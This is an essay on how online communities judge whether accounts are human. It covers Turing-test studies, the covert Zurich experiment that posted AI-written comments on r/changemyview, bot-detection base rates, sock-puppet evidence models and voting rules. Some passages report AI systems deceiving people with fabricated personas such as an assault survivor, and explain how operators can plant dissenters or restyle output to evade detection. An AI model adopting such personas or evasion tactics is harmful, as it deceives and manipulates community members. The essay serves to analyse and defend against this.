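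Members of the Usenet group alt.hackers could post only by working out how to bypass the posting system, so every message showed that its author had the skill the group cared about. It is hard to think of a message that would similarly show its author is human, because a program can type almost anything a person can.

Photographs once helped people judge whether an account belonged to a real person. In a weightlifting group, a member backed up claims of strength by posting a picture, and others challenged a boastful rival to do the same. The rival could have used a stranger's photograph, but someone might have recognised it. An image generator can create a new picture, so there is no stranger's photograph to recognise. Some platforms now ask for a live video instead, which is harder to fake.

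Many sites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles that are meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026), in *Human Challenge Oracle*, note that this difference keeps shrinking as AI improves. A CAPTCHA at sign-up checks an account only once, so an operator can pay a person to solve it and then have software run the account.

Maleki and colleagues propose sending every account a new puzzle in each period, with a few seconds to answer. An operator who employs m people, each able to solve at most k puzzles per period, can keep at most m × k accounts active. At that limit, the operator would have to double the workforce to double the number of accounts.

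The cost to an operator depends on k. If each account had to solve one ten-second puzzle a day, at a time of its own choosing, one worker could keep 2,880 accounts active in an eight-hour shift. Sending puzzles to all accounts at the same moment would prevent this, but would also lock out honest members who were asleep. The proof also treats automated solvers as negligible because they rarely succeed, but an operator with 10,000 accounts and a solver that works one time in ten would keep about 1,000 of them without employing anybody. Maleki and colleagues openly assume that people will always be clearly better than machines at some kind of puzzle, and the scheme depends on this assumption.

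### What Turing tests have found

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges chat with both for five minutes, knowing that one was a machine. Some models received only basic instructions. Others were also told to play an introverted young person familiar with internet culture and slang, an instruction called a persona prompt. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that the participants were 126 students and 158 people from an online survey platform. The journal version of the work, published in May 2026, included a second experiment with 205 new participants, 15-minute chats and a newer model.

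| System | Persona prompt | Length of chat | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple 1960s program | no | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
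| ELIZA | no | 15 minutes | 17% |

Judges facing GPT-4.5 with a persona correctly identified the machine less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. Tripling the length of the chat did not help judges identify LLaMa. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

A test in Finland casts doubt on whether people can tell a model from a human. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes games in which ChatGPT 5.2 played the imitator, following instructions that a chatbot wrote from a description of the experiment. The researchers expected the model to fail, because it had presumably seen much less Finnish than English in training. At the end of their games, 17 of the 36 judges correctly identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided.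 The researchers also told the model how long the human's answer was, so that length would not give it away, which may have helped it.

The Finnish judges' reasons show how a signal can reverse. In 23 rounds, judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and they were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. Across the 17 firm judgments, colloquial language had a likelihood ratio of 2/15, or about 0.13, in favour of a human, so a judge who took it as a sign of a model would have been right 15 times. That approach would stop working if somebody told the model to write more formally. In earlier games of this kind, where people tried to pass as members of a group they did not belong to, language was consistently the most accurate clue.

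Other approaches worked somewhat better. Judges who relied on their knowledge of language models' habits and limits were right more often than wrong, though over only 24 rounds this could be luck. In a 2025 test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen also describe, the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In Finland, however, judges who relied on bodily experience and physical surroundings did no better than chance in 14 rounds. The San Diego students did slightly better than the online participants, possibly because they could ask about their campus. Owners of the same kind of bicycle could likewise ask each other about it, as long as the answers aren't in an old thread that a program can read.

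Forum members usually read conversations between other people and don't get to question anyone. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), people who read transcripts of Turing tests judged GPT-4 to be more human than the actual humans. Having more to read may not help much. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to tell real group discussions from ones a model had generated in the style of social media, and the length of the discussion had no significant effect on their success.

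Software does better than this, but not well enough to settle individual cases. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave language models pairs of dialogues and asked them to choose the one between two humans. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right about 78% of the time. Earlier in the year, people were still better than AI at judging speech. Human listeners in *Human or Machine?* (2026) were right 73% of the time, compared with 63% for the best AI judge.

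### A secret experiment on Reddit

Unlike the judges in most of these tests, members of r/changemyview did not know that they might be dealing with a machine. On this Reddit forum of 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from November 2024 to March 2025 to test whether they could change people's minds. Researchers reviewed the comments before posting them. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments and that their personas included a sexual assault survivor and a domestic violence counsellor.

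The moderators learned about the experiment when the researchers wrote to them. They then informed the members in a long announcement, which Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes. Reddit's spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the team's 34 accounts, hiding their posts without telling the operator, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. Spam filters often react to how an account behaves, so these bans do not show that the software detected AI writing.

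Some members may have had suspicions and scrolled on. The personas also made suspicions awkward to voice. Asking a self-described assault survivor for proof is cruel if the story is true, an extreme case of Donath's point about the burden of checking honest people. This gives manipulators a reason to choose such stories.

The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and its moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes the moderators calling the project "psychological manipulation." Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level." The researchers admitted breaking the rule but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it.

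The moderators contrasted this with an experiment by OpenAI, which had used an offline archive of the forum. An archive lets researchers compare the persuasiveness of human and AI arguments without deceiving the people in the discussion. It can't show whether a live community would notice AI accounts, which is the better argument for a covert test. But a community could consent in advance to a covert test at some unannounced time in the coming year, much as an office agrees to fire drills, and could rule out personas that exploit sympathy for victims.

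### When half of the flagged accounts are people

Moderators who want to remove automated accounts have to decide how much to trust a positive test. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 new accounts and has a test that flags 90% of automated accounts and 5% of people, which is much better than the human judges did in any of the experiments above. The test is 18 times as likely to flag an automated account as a person (a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18), but the probability that a flagged account is automated also depends on how many of the new accounts are automated.

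| Share of new accounts that are automated | Automated accounts flagged | People flagged | People as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 18% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 5% |

If 5% of accounts are programs, a moderator who bans every flagged account bans more people than programs, but if 50% are, only about one ban in twenty falls on a person. Similarly, a moderator who removes a post because it seems AI-written can't know how likely a mistake is without some idea of how common AI-written posts are.

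There are few reliable figures for how much online activity is AI-generated. *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) puts AI-generated material at around 5% on Reddit and Wikipedia and as much as 40% on LinkedIn. These figures describe content, and the share of AI among new accounts could be quite different. Estimates made with a detector also include the detector's mistakes. A detector that flags 5% of human writing as AI will report 5% AI on a site that has none.

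Intuition is a much worse test than the one in the table. The listeners in *Human or Machine?* recognised 84% of the conversations that involved a machine, but they mistook 30% of the human conversations for machine ones. If moderators with the same error rates judged 10,000 new accounts, 5% of them automated, about 87% of the accounts they flagged would belong to people.

Testing every post makes active members more likely to be wrongly flagged. If each post by a human has a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, and the mistakes are independent, someone who writes 20 posts has a 64% chance of at least one false flag. In practice the mistakes are probably related, because a person's style stays much the same, so a few members get most of the false flags.

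A second test can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. With two unrelated tests of this quality and 5% automated accounts, only about 6% of the accounts that fail both belong to people, but 19% of the automated accounts pass at least one. If both tests flag formal phrasing, the second adds very little.

### Who gets accused

Gilbert studies online communities and moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer questions about history. Its members increasingly accuse each other of being AI or using it. The forum does have AI-powered bots, but Gilbert says they are rarely the ones accused. The accused are often human experts, and one was a famous historian and longtime contributor. Contributors like that are so unlikely to be bots to begin with that even a good test would usually be wrong when it flagged one.

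AskHistorians' own standards may make its human members easier to mistake for chatbots. The forum removes short answers and jokes and requires thorough, comprehensive replies, which many readers now associate with chatbots. In the Finnish test, the instructions the chatbot wrote told the imitator to avoid textbook structure, lists, overly balanced arguments and constant friendliness. A careful operator will follow such advice, but a historian who has always written in a structured way has no reason to change. Dolan reports that judges in the American tests tended to take typing mistakes and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. An expert forum that relied on those signs would penalise the careful, knowledgeable members it most wants.

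According to Gilbert, accusations fall disproportionately on people with disabilities and on people learning English, especially those from former Commonwealth countries. Some of these writers may have learned a formal kind of English at school that now looks artificial to others. A test with a low overall error rate can still wrongly flag many people in such a group. Suppose 10% of a forum's human members write English as a second language, and a test wrongly flags 20% of them but about 3% of everyone else. The test wrongly flags about 5% of human members overall, but about 40% of the people it wrongly flags are second-language writers.

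AskHistorians removes public accusations, permits some uses of AI and lets members appeal. Gilbert admits that its moderators still sometimes ban real people, and has seen members withdraw after being wrongly flagged. The moderators used to spend their time judging expertise, and now they also have to judge whether the writer is human.

Usenet had this problem before language models existed. Donath describes a college student who asked a motorcycle group whether a very powerful motorcycle would make a good first bike. Most readers decided that the post was a troll, meant to provoke angry replies, and some noted that the student was not writing from a university address. One reader was more frightened that the question might be sincere. Donath observes that groups on the lookout for trolls reject many honest beginners.

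If honest beginners leave, automated accounts make up a larger share of those who remain. For example, if 5% of 10,000 newcomers are automated and half of the human newcomers leave, the automated share rises to about 9.5%. Members then have more reason to be suspicious of the next newcomer.

General warnings can also make people doubt things that are real. In two online survey experiments, telling people about deepfakes did not make them better at spotting manipulated videos, but it did make them more likely to think genuine ones were fake. Harris discusses the philosopher Regina Rini's argument that this doubt helps liars dismiss recordings that expose them. A battery manufacturer could similarly dismiss an owner's truthful report of a fire by suggesting that the account that posted it is a bot, and the owner could not easily prove otherwise.

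## When many accounts agree

Two more accounts reply to the post about the battery fire and report the same defect. A week later there are ten such reports and no denials. The bicycle owner still can't check any of them, but ten people are less likely to all make the same mistake than one person is to make it. How much less likely depends on whether the reports are independent. Reports are independent if, given the truth about the claim, one person's report makes another's no more or less likely.

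### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known argument for trusting large groups. Suppose voters choose independently between two answers, one of which is correct, and each voter has the same probability, greater than one half, of choosing correctly. Condorcet's jury theorem states that the majority is then more likely to be right in a larger group than in a smaller one (comparing groups of odd size, to avoid ties), and that the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, describe results of this kind as the technical core of the argument that democracies tend to make good decisions.

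If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 voters about 98% of the time. This improvement depends on voters making their mistakes independently. If 100 of the 101 copy the remaining one, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

A manipulator can do serious damage without controlling a majority. Suppose the correct answer is no, and the manipulator runs 10 of the 101 accounts and has them all vote yes. The majority is then right about 81% of the time, even though the honest members are as competent as before. With 20 such accounts, it is right only about a third of the time.

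Two owners who both know a lot about batteries will often agree, but they are still independent in the sense that matters here if the truth about the battery fully explains their agreement. *Independence Revisited*, a chapter on the theorem, points out that a lack of contact between voters is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence. For example, owners who have never met may all have read the same misleading review.

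Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call independence "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. For example, if there is a 10% chance that every owner has believed the same misleading review, a million owners will be wrong at least 10% of the time. The theorem describes an honest crowd reasonably well, but it does not cover a crowd of fake accounts created by one person.

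### Believers who rely on one another

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice choosing between two rival experts should count how many others agree with each. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A novice who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from hearing that a thousand followers share it. Similarly, a rumour is no more credible after four people repeat it, if all four accepted it uncritically from the same source.

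Goldman supports this with likelihood ratios. Let H be the claim that the battery has a defect, X the first account's report of one and Y the second account's. The ratio for both reports together is:

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The combined weight of two matching reports is the weight of the first multiplied by a factor for what the second adds. A blind follower repeats a guru's claim whether or not it is true, so the second factor is 1 and the follower's report adds nothing. The factor is also 1 if the follower repeats only 40% of the guru's claims, as long as that percentage is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The second report adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

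Suppose the first report of a defect has a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning it is four times as likely to appear if the defect is real as if it isn't. If a second owner reposts it without checking, the ratio stays at 4. Now suppose the second owner tests a battery before reposting, and the test always confirms a real defect and catches a false alarm half the time. The repost then multiplies the ratio by 1 / 0.5 = 2, for a total of 8. A second report from an equally competent, independent owner would instead bring the total to 16.

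A small group can therefore outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable or less dependent on each other. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, people may assume that experts' opinions are independent and simply count them. Goldman replied that this is a poor default because people in the same field very often share influences. It is even worse for forum accounts, which may all be run by one person.

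Jennifer Lackey argues against the usual assumption that several peers who disagree with someone count for more than one peer only if their beliefs are independent (Christensen and Lackey 2013, *Introduction* to a volume on disagreement). Peers are people with the same evidence and the same ability to assess it.

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains Lackey's argument using a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad first checks the answer, or at least considers whether Beth is good at logic, his agreement adds some support, because he might have decided not to copy. If he would have copied anyone, his agreement adds nothing, but Lackey says this is because copying blindly is irrational, so Chad isn't Beth's peer. On this argument, neither case requires a special principle that dependent opinions don't count.

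Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time. One woman, Dawn, judges by its head movements, which are equally reliable. If nobody ever misapplies either method, and Dawn says female while the millions say male, an observer should think the two answers equally likely. Their millions of opinions count as one because anyone who knew the first could have predicted the rest. For the same reason, if a thousand bicycle owners paste the same list of symptoms into the same chatbot and post its answer, their posts provide little more evidence than one post would.

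An unpredictable opinion can still add no evidence. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he gives the opposite answer. He sometimes disagrees with Beth, but his answer provides no evidence about logic beyond what hers provides. An operator can randomize answers the same way to make a set of personas look less uniform.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is true in general and thinks this matters for rumours. Coady has a point, because some owners would stop passing on a rumour about their own bicycle if it contradicted their experience. A rumour that is still spreading has therefore survived a weak test. But Goldman's second factor can already measure that test, since it is above 1 whenever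 people are more likely to drop a false rumour than a true one.

This dispute makes little difference for sock puppets. Lackey's best cases involve a second person who could have refused to agree. Here there is no second person, because one operator runs both accounts and decided that they would agree before either one posted.

### One operator behind every account

The model of a single account extends easily to a group. Suppose the bicycle owner asks n accounts about the defect and they all answer. With probability s, one manipulator runs all of them and has each say yes whatever the truth is. Otherwise the accounts are sincere and independent, and each says yes with probability t if there is a defect and f if there isn't. The likelihood ratio when all n say yes is:

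((1 − s)tⁿ + s) / ((1 − s)fⁿ + s)

As before, the table uses t = 0.8, f = 0.2 and a starting credence of 0.1 for the owner. Except in the second column, there is initially a 5% chance that a manipulator runs every account.

| Accounts, all saying yes | Ratio if s = 0 | Ratio if s = 0.05 | Owner's credence in the defect | Probability that one manipulator runs them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.4 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
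| 3 | 64 | 9.3 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 7.2 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 3.0 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.98 |

Three agreeing accounts are the most persuasive here, and twenty are less persuasive than one. If there is a defect, twenty sincere owners who are each right 80% of the time will all say yes only about 1% of the time, while a manipulator's twenty accounts will always all say yes. As the number of accounts grows, unanimity therefore becomes much better evidence of a manipulator than of a defect.

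The ratio cannot exceed 1/s, which is 20 in this case, however many accounts agree. If s, the chance of a manipulator, is only 1 in 1,000, this limit rises to 1,000, but the ratio peaks at about 250, with five accounts, and then falls.

Unanimity is suspicious only when honest people would sometimes disagree. If sincere owners never made mistakes, the ratio would stay at 20 for any number of accounts. It is suspicious when ten strangers agree about the cause of a fire, but not when ten accounts agree that a repair shop closes on Sundays, because hardly anyone who had been there would get that wrong.

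In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern in other settings. They imagine a Roman pot that came from either Britain or Italy, and a laboratory test for British clay that is wrong 30% of the time. In 1% of pots, whichever country they came from, the maker added a contaminant that makes the test positive 90% of the time. Each positive result up to the fifth makes a British origin more likely. After that, each further positive result makes contamination more likely, and the probability of a British origin falls back towards 50%.

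They also apply the model to police line-ups, using error rates from experiments with witnesses. If 1 line-up in 100 is strongly biased against the suspect, and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses unanimously identify the suspect. If only 1 in 10,000 is biased, ten witnesses who agree are still weaker evidence than three.

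Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law that acquitted a defendant in a capital case if every judge voted to convict. In their model, when 23 judges all vote to convict, the probability of guilt is barely better than chance. The Talmud instead explains the rule by the court's duty to delay sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

An exposed campaign can still carry a little information. Gunn and colleagues note that if most contaminated pots are British, signs of contamination are themselves evidence of a British origin. A rival seller may likewise be more willing to attack a product that has a defect. If the chance of a campaign is 8% when there is a defect and 4% when there isn't, the ratio for a very large unanimous group approaches 2 instead of 1.

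A manipulator who understands this will add a dissenter. Suppose half of all manipulators with ten accounts have all ten say yes, and the other half have nine say yes and one say no. With s still at 0.05, ten out of ten has a ratio of about 5, and nine out of ten has a ratio of about 11. Manipulators are equally likely to produce either result, but honest groups produce nine out of ten more often, so it is stronger evidence. If every manipulator planted a dissenter, the ratio for nine out of ten would fall to about 6, and unanimity would become extremely convincing again. Readers therefore can't rely on a fixed rule about how much disagreement looks natural.

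Manipulators can also do better with fewer accounts, since three personas take less work to run than twenty and, in this model, persuade more. A handful of accounts pressing the same complaint may be enough to influence a tired volunteer, as seems to have happened before an attack on the file-compression software xz. If manipulators come to prefer groups of three, readers should use a higher s for groups of three than for groups of twenty.

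### When only supporters post

The model assumes that all n accounts had to speak, like witnesses called to a police line-up. On a forum, people choose whether to post, and an owner whose battery works has little reason to say so. If only people who believe there is a defect post, every post will agree whether or not there is one, so the agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. The evidence is then the number of people who posted, compared with the numbers expected with and without a defect.

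Suppose a forum has enough sincere members that about ten would report a fire in a given month if the model had a defect, and about four would report fires with other causes if it didn't. If members post independently, k reports are about 2.5ᵏ × e⁻⁶ times as likely with a defect as without one. Ten reports are about 24 times as likely, and seven are about 1.5 times as likely. Four are only about a tenth as likely, so they are fairly strong evidence against a defect, even though everyone who posted said there was one.

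This makes a manipulator's job easier. Unanimity no longer looks strange, because the silence of satisfied owners explains it, so the manipulator only has to add more posts. Adding six planted posts to four honest ones would move a trusting reader from a ratio of 0.1 to 24. To judge the number of posts properly, readers need to know how many people could have posted, and where accounts are easy to make, even the people who run the forum often don't know that.

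The quality of the reports matters too. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) describes cases in which one more piece of weak support makes a hypothesis less probable. Many weak reports suggest that many people are looking into the question, and if the hypothesis were true, some of them should have found better evidence. Thirty accounts reporting that a friend's battery overheated, without one fire-service report among them, may be worse evidence than three. Psychologists have found that weak evidence sometimes makes people less convinced, and have generally explained this as a mistake, but in cases like this one it may be good reasoning.

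### Voting rules that extra accounts cannot exploit

Forums often settle questions by counting votes. Under majority rule, anyone who can easily open another account has a reason to do so. Computer scientists call a voting rule false-name-proof if no voter ever benefits from casting additional votes.

In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) identified the voting rules that treat all options alike and never let anyone gain by voting from extra accounts or by not voting. With two options, the most responsive of these rules chooses an option if it gets every vote and otherwise flips a coin. Under that rule, if 100 accounts vote to ban a seller and one votes against, the forum flips a coin.

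A rule that treats both options alike gives each a 50% chance when the vote is tied. If one more vote for banning the seller raised the chance of a ban, somebody who had already voted for it could gain by casting that extra vote under another name, so the rule must leave the chance at 50%. The same argument applies to each further vote, however large the lead becomes. It doesn't apply when all votes are for one option, because that option is already certain to win and extra votes can't help it.

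In a large group, a vote under such a rule usually ends in a coin flip. If each of 100 members independently has a 95% chance of supporting a proposal, they will all support it only about 0.6% of the time. With three or more options, Conitzer's rules draw two at random and choose one only if every voter prefers it to the other. Even if all members rank three options in the same order, their favourite wins only two times in three, because the draw sometimes leaves it out.

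These results assume that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer's *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (2008) assumes instead that each voter's first vote is free and each additional one costs c, a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. If both options have at least one vote, the paper's rule gives the leading option a probability of ½ + c × (its lead), up to a maximum of 1. An extra vote then raises the chance of winning by at most c, so it is never worth more than it costs. If c is 0.15, an option that leads by three votes to two wins 65% of the time, and a lead of four guarantees a win. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority's preferred option wins approaches 1.

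This is encouraging only if votes are expensive compared with what is at stake. One vendor sells Reddit upvotes for two cents each. If a seller would gain $200 from winning a vote, c is 0.0001. A lead of 100 votes then gives the leading option only a 51% chance of winning, and it needs a lead of 5,000 to be certain.

Groups of voters can also share the cost of extra votes, and a rule that resists this must be even less responsive. When the cost is c = 0.1, an option that leads by 200 votes to 100 is certain to win under the original rule but has only about a 57% chance under the best rule that resists groups. Wagman and Conitzer show that in very large electorates with this cost, if between a third and two thirds of voters favour each option, that rule goes against the majority at least 40% of the time.

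Communities can avoid Conitzer's result by favouring the status quo over the other options. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes rules that do this, so that fake voters can't impose a change that genuine voters don't want. If fake accounts cast a share σ of the votes, the community can require a change to win more than (1 + σ)/2 of all votes. Even if every fake account supports the change, it then passes only if more than half of the genuine voters support it. With σ at 20%, the threshold is 60% of all votes.

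However, this makes it easier for fake accounts to block changes. If they cast 20% of the votes and all oppose a change, more than 75% of genuine voters have to support it for it to pass. Once fake accounts cast a third of the votes, they can block any change even if every genuine voter wants it. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* reports the same limit.

Low turnout among genuine members makes the limit easier to reach. *Safe Voting* (2020) studies this problem. If 20% of a forum's accounts are fake and all of them vote, but only half of the genuine members do, the fake accounts cast a third of the votes. Moderators also need an upper estimate of σ to set the threshold, and if their estimate is too low, the protection fails without any visible sign.

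### Manufactured consensus

Paterson argues that sock puppets mislead people about how many participants a conversation has and how those participants are related. They can do this even if every sentence they post is true. They can also vouch for each other, and so make a newcomer look like a trusted member.

Software makes it practical to run many such personas at once. In a January 2026 *Science* article, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warned that groups of cooperating AI agents could infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus. Older bots were often easy to spot because they repeated the same text, but coordinated agents can divide up the work, respond to what people say and disagree with each other about small things. The article proposes policies but reports no experiment, so it does not establish how many people's minds such a swarm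 would change.

*Social Influence Bias* (2013) measured the effect of fake votes. Working with a social news site, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly chose some of more than 100,000 new comments and gave each a single fake upvote. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote these comments, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect on average, because other readers tended to correct them.

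The experiment measured scores, not whether readers believed the comments, and the site's members may not be typical. But it shows how a fake vote can affect the genuine votes that follow. A reader who upvotes a comment because it already has an upvote is partly repeating someone else's opinion, so the later votes are not independent even though they come from different people. Removing the fake vote would not remove the genuine votes it attracted.

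Votes were also central to the closure of the news site Digg in March 2026. In its letter to users, *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), the company said spammers noticed at launch that links from Digg still counted for a lot in Google's rankings. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors' tools, but "none of it was enough." The company concluded that a community platform has lost its foundation once it can't trust its votes and comments.

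Digg didn't say in the letter what share of votes were fake or how it identified the accounts it banned. It was also laying off staff, which gave it a reason to blame its problems on bots, though it blamed its established rivals too. Its account of the spammers' motive is plausible, because a link on Digg could be valuable to a seller even if few people visited the site.

That motive is particularly dangerous for a new site. An operator with 1,000 accounts casts half the votes on a new site with 1,000 genuine voters, but about 1% on a site with 99,000.

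## How to treat newcomers

A community that expects fake accounts can trust every new account less, give it fewer votes, and delay its posts. But an honest person who joined this morning looks just like a banned member who has come back under another name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999; journal version 2001) proved that, under certain assumptions, a community can't avoid putting honest newcomers at a disadvantage because of this. They call the worse treatment that newcomers accept until they have a record "dues".

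### A game with disposable names

Suppose members of the bicycle forum swap spare parts by post. In each period the forum pairs its members at random, and each member of a pair sends the other either a working part (cooperates) or an empty box (defects). If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one defects, the defector gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both defect, both get 0. A member therefore gains 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other member does.

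At the end of each period, a fraction α of the members leave for reasons of their own, and the same number of new members arrive. If α is 0.1, the average stay is ten periods. Everyone can look up what an account has done, but not who runs it.

Cooperation is easy to sustain if nobody can change names. Members cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous period. A cheater gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next period, when the new partner sends an empty box. There is a 10% chance that the cheater has left by then, so the expected loss is 1.8, which is still more than the gain.

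This arrangement fails when people can change names freely. The cheat gains 1, abandons the account and returns under a new name, and the next partner cooperates because the new account has done nothing wrong. A community that gives every newcomer full trust lets people do this as often as they like.

Members could instead agree to stop cooperating as soon as anyone defects. In theory that deters everybody, but members can also defect by accident, for example when a parcel gets lost. If each of 10,000 members has a 1 in 1,000 chance of defecting by accident in each period, only about one period in 22,000 passes without a defection, so cooperation would end almost at once. Softening the rule so that members mistreat newcomers only after a period with a defection hardly helps, because nearly every period has one.

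Dues avoid this problem. Established members cooperate with each other, and newcomers cooperate with everyone. Established members sometimes send newcomers an empty box, which the newcomers have to accept. Anyone who breaks these rules has to start again as a newcomer.

At α = 0.1, dues deter cheating if established members cheat newcomers about 58.5% of the time. A cheat who starts again has a 0.9 chance of remaining in the next period. The cheat then has a 0.9 chance of meeting an established member, who may take 2 from them, and a 0.1 chance of meeting another newcomer, from whom they could have taken an extra 1 without starting again. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.585 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1), or about 1, which cancels the gain from cheating.

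Each time an established member cheats a newcomer, the two together gain 1 instead of 2. The average payoff over all members and periods is 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 for full cooperation. The table gives values for a large community where mistakes are rare.

| Share of members replaced each period (α) | Average stay, in periods | How often established members cheat newcomers | Average payoff |
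|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 52% | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 54% | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 58% | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 69% | 0.89 |

An equilibrium is an arrangement in which nobody gains by being the only one to behave differently. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does noticeably better than these figures, provided that α is below 0.3, the community is large and mistakes never stop entirely. Established members have to do enough better than newcomers that nobody wants to start again with a new identity, and the least wasteful way to create that gap is to let them cheat newcomers. When they do, the newcomer loses 2 and the established member gains 1, for a net loss of 1. If the two refused to trade, each would lose 1, so the community would lose twice as much while penalizing the newcomer half as much.

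For the same reason, Friedman and Resnick expect schemes that start newcomers on low-stakes trades to be less efficient than dues that benefit somebody. People who traded cards for the game Magic online had already settled on a practice similar to dues, in which the trader without a reputation sent a card first and risked getting nothing back.

The 5% loss falls mainly on newcomers. At α = 0.1, a newcomer's first period is worth slightly less than 0 instead of 1. A newcomer who stays for ten periods can expect to recover about half of these dues by cheating later newcomers, but one who came to ask a single question recovers nothing.

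### Paying to join

An entry fee discourages people from starting again under a new identity, and it wastes nothing because somebody else receives the money. It works badly when some members are much richer than others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a fee affects rich players only 1% as much as poor players.

A rich player who cheats gains 1 but must then pay the entry fee again. Because a rich player values the fee at only 1% of its face value, it has to be about 100 to deter cheating, or 111 after allowing for the chance that the cheater leaves before paying. But a poor player's whole stay is worth only about 10, so a poor player would never join at that price. A fee of 9 would let poor players in, but a rich player would count it as a loss of only 0.09 and could profitably cheat in every period.

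In real communities, a $5 entry fee may put off a student with one question about a battery, but it won't stop a seller who expects to make $200 from a planted review. Friedman and Resnick preferred identifiers that each person could get only once per community, but somebody has to check who already has one.

### Where the model and real forums differ

The theorem assumes a complete public record of what each account has done. A game server can log every move, but most communities depend on what members report, and Friedman and Resnick set aside how reliable those reports are. They note that eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, had to urge users to leave negative feedback when a trade went badly, apparently because users feared getting it in return. A discussion forum's record is even worse. If a rival seller invents a battery fire, readers can't tell that they have been cheated, so the account's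 history stays clean.

In the model, community members meet at random, and each uses one account at a time. But on a site where people choose whom to deal with, someone with several accounts can have them praise one another, giving each a good record without dealing with a stranger.

The gain from cheating is also always the same. Suppose one deception were worth 50, and an honest newcomer's whole stay were worth about 10. Honest newcomers would not pay dues of more than 10, and dues that low would not deter the deception.

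Requirements for newcomers deter manipulators only if they are roughly as hard for a manipulator to meet as for anyone else. Many forums run on Discourse, a program that restricts new accounts until they have been active for a while. According to *Restrictions on postings by new users*, a thread on the Haskell programming language's forum, an account reaches the first level of trust by opening 5 topics, reading 30 posts and spending 10 minutes reading. This is a slight nuisance for a person, but a script can do it for a thousand accounts at once.

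In the model, the same number of newcomers arrive in every period, however badly the members treat them, but real newcomers can go elsewhere. Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies. Someone calling herself Kim, who said she was 15, deceived the group for months. Afterwards the members agreed to give a coordinator proof that they had premature babies. The suspicion put off some newcomers, and many existing members stopped posting because they felt betrayed.

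### What barriers do to participation

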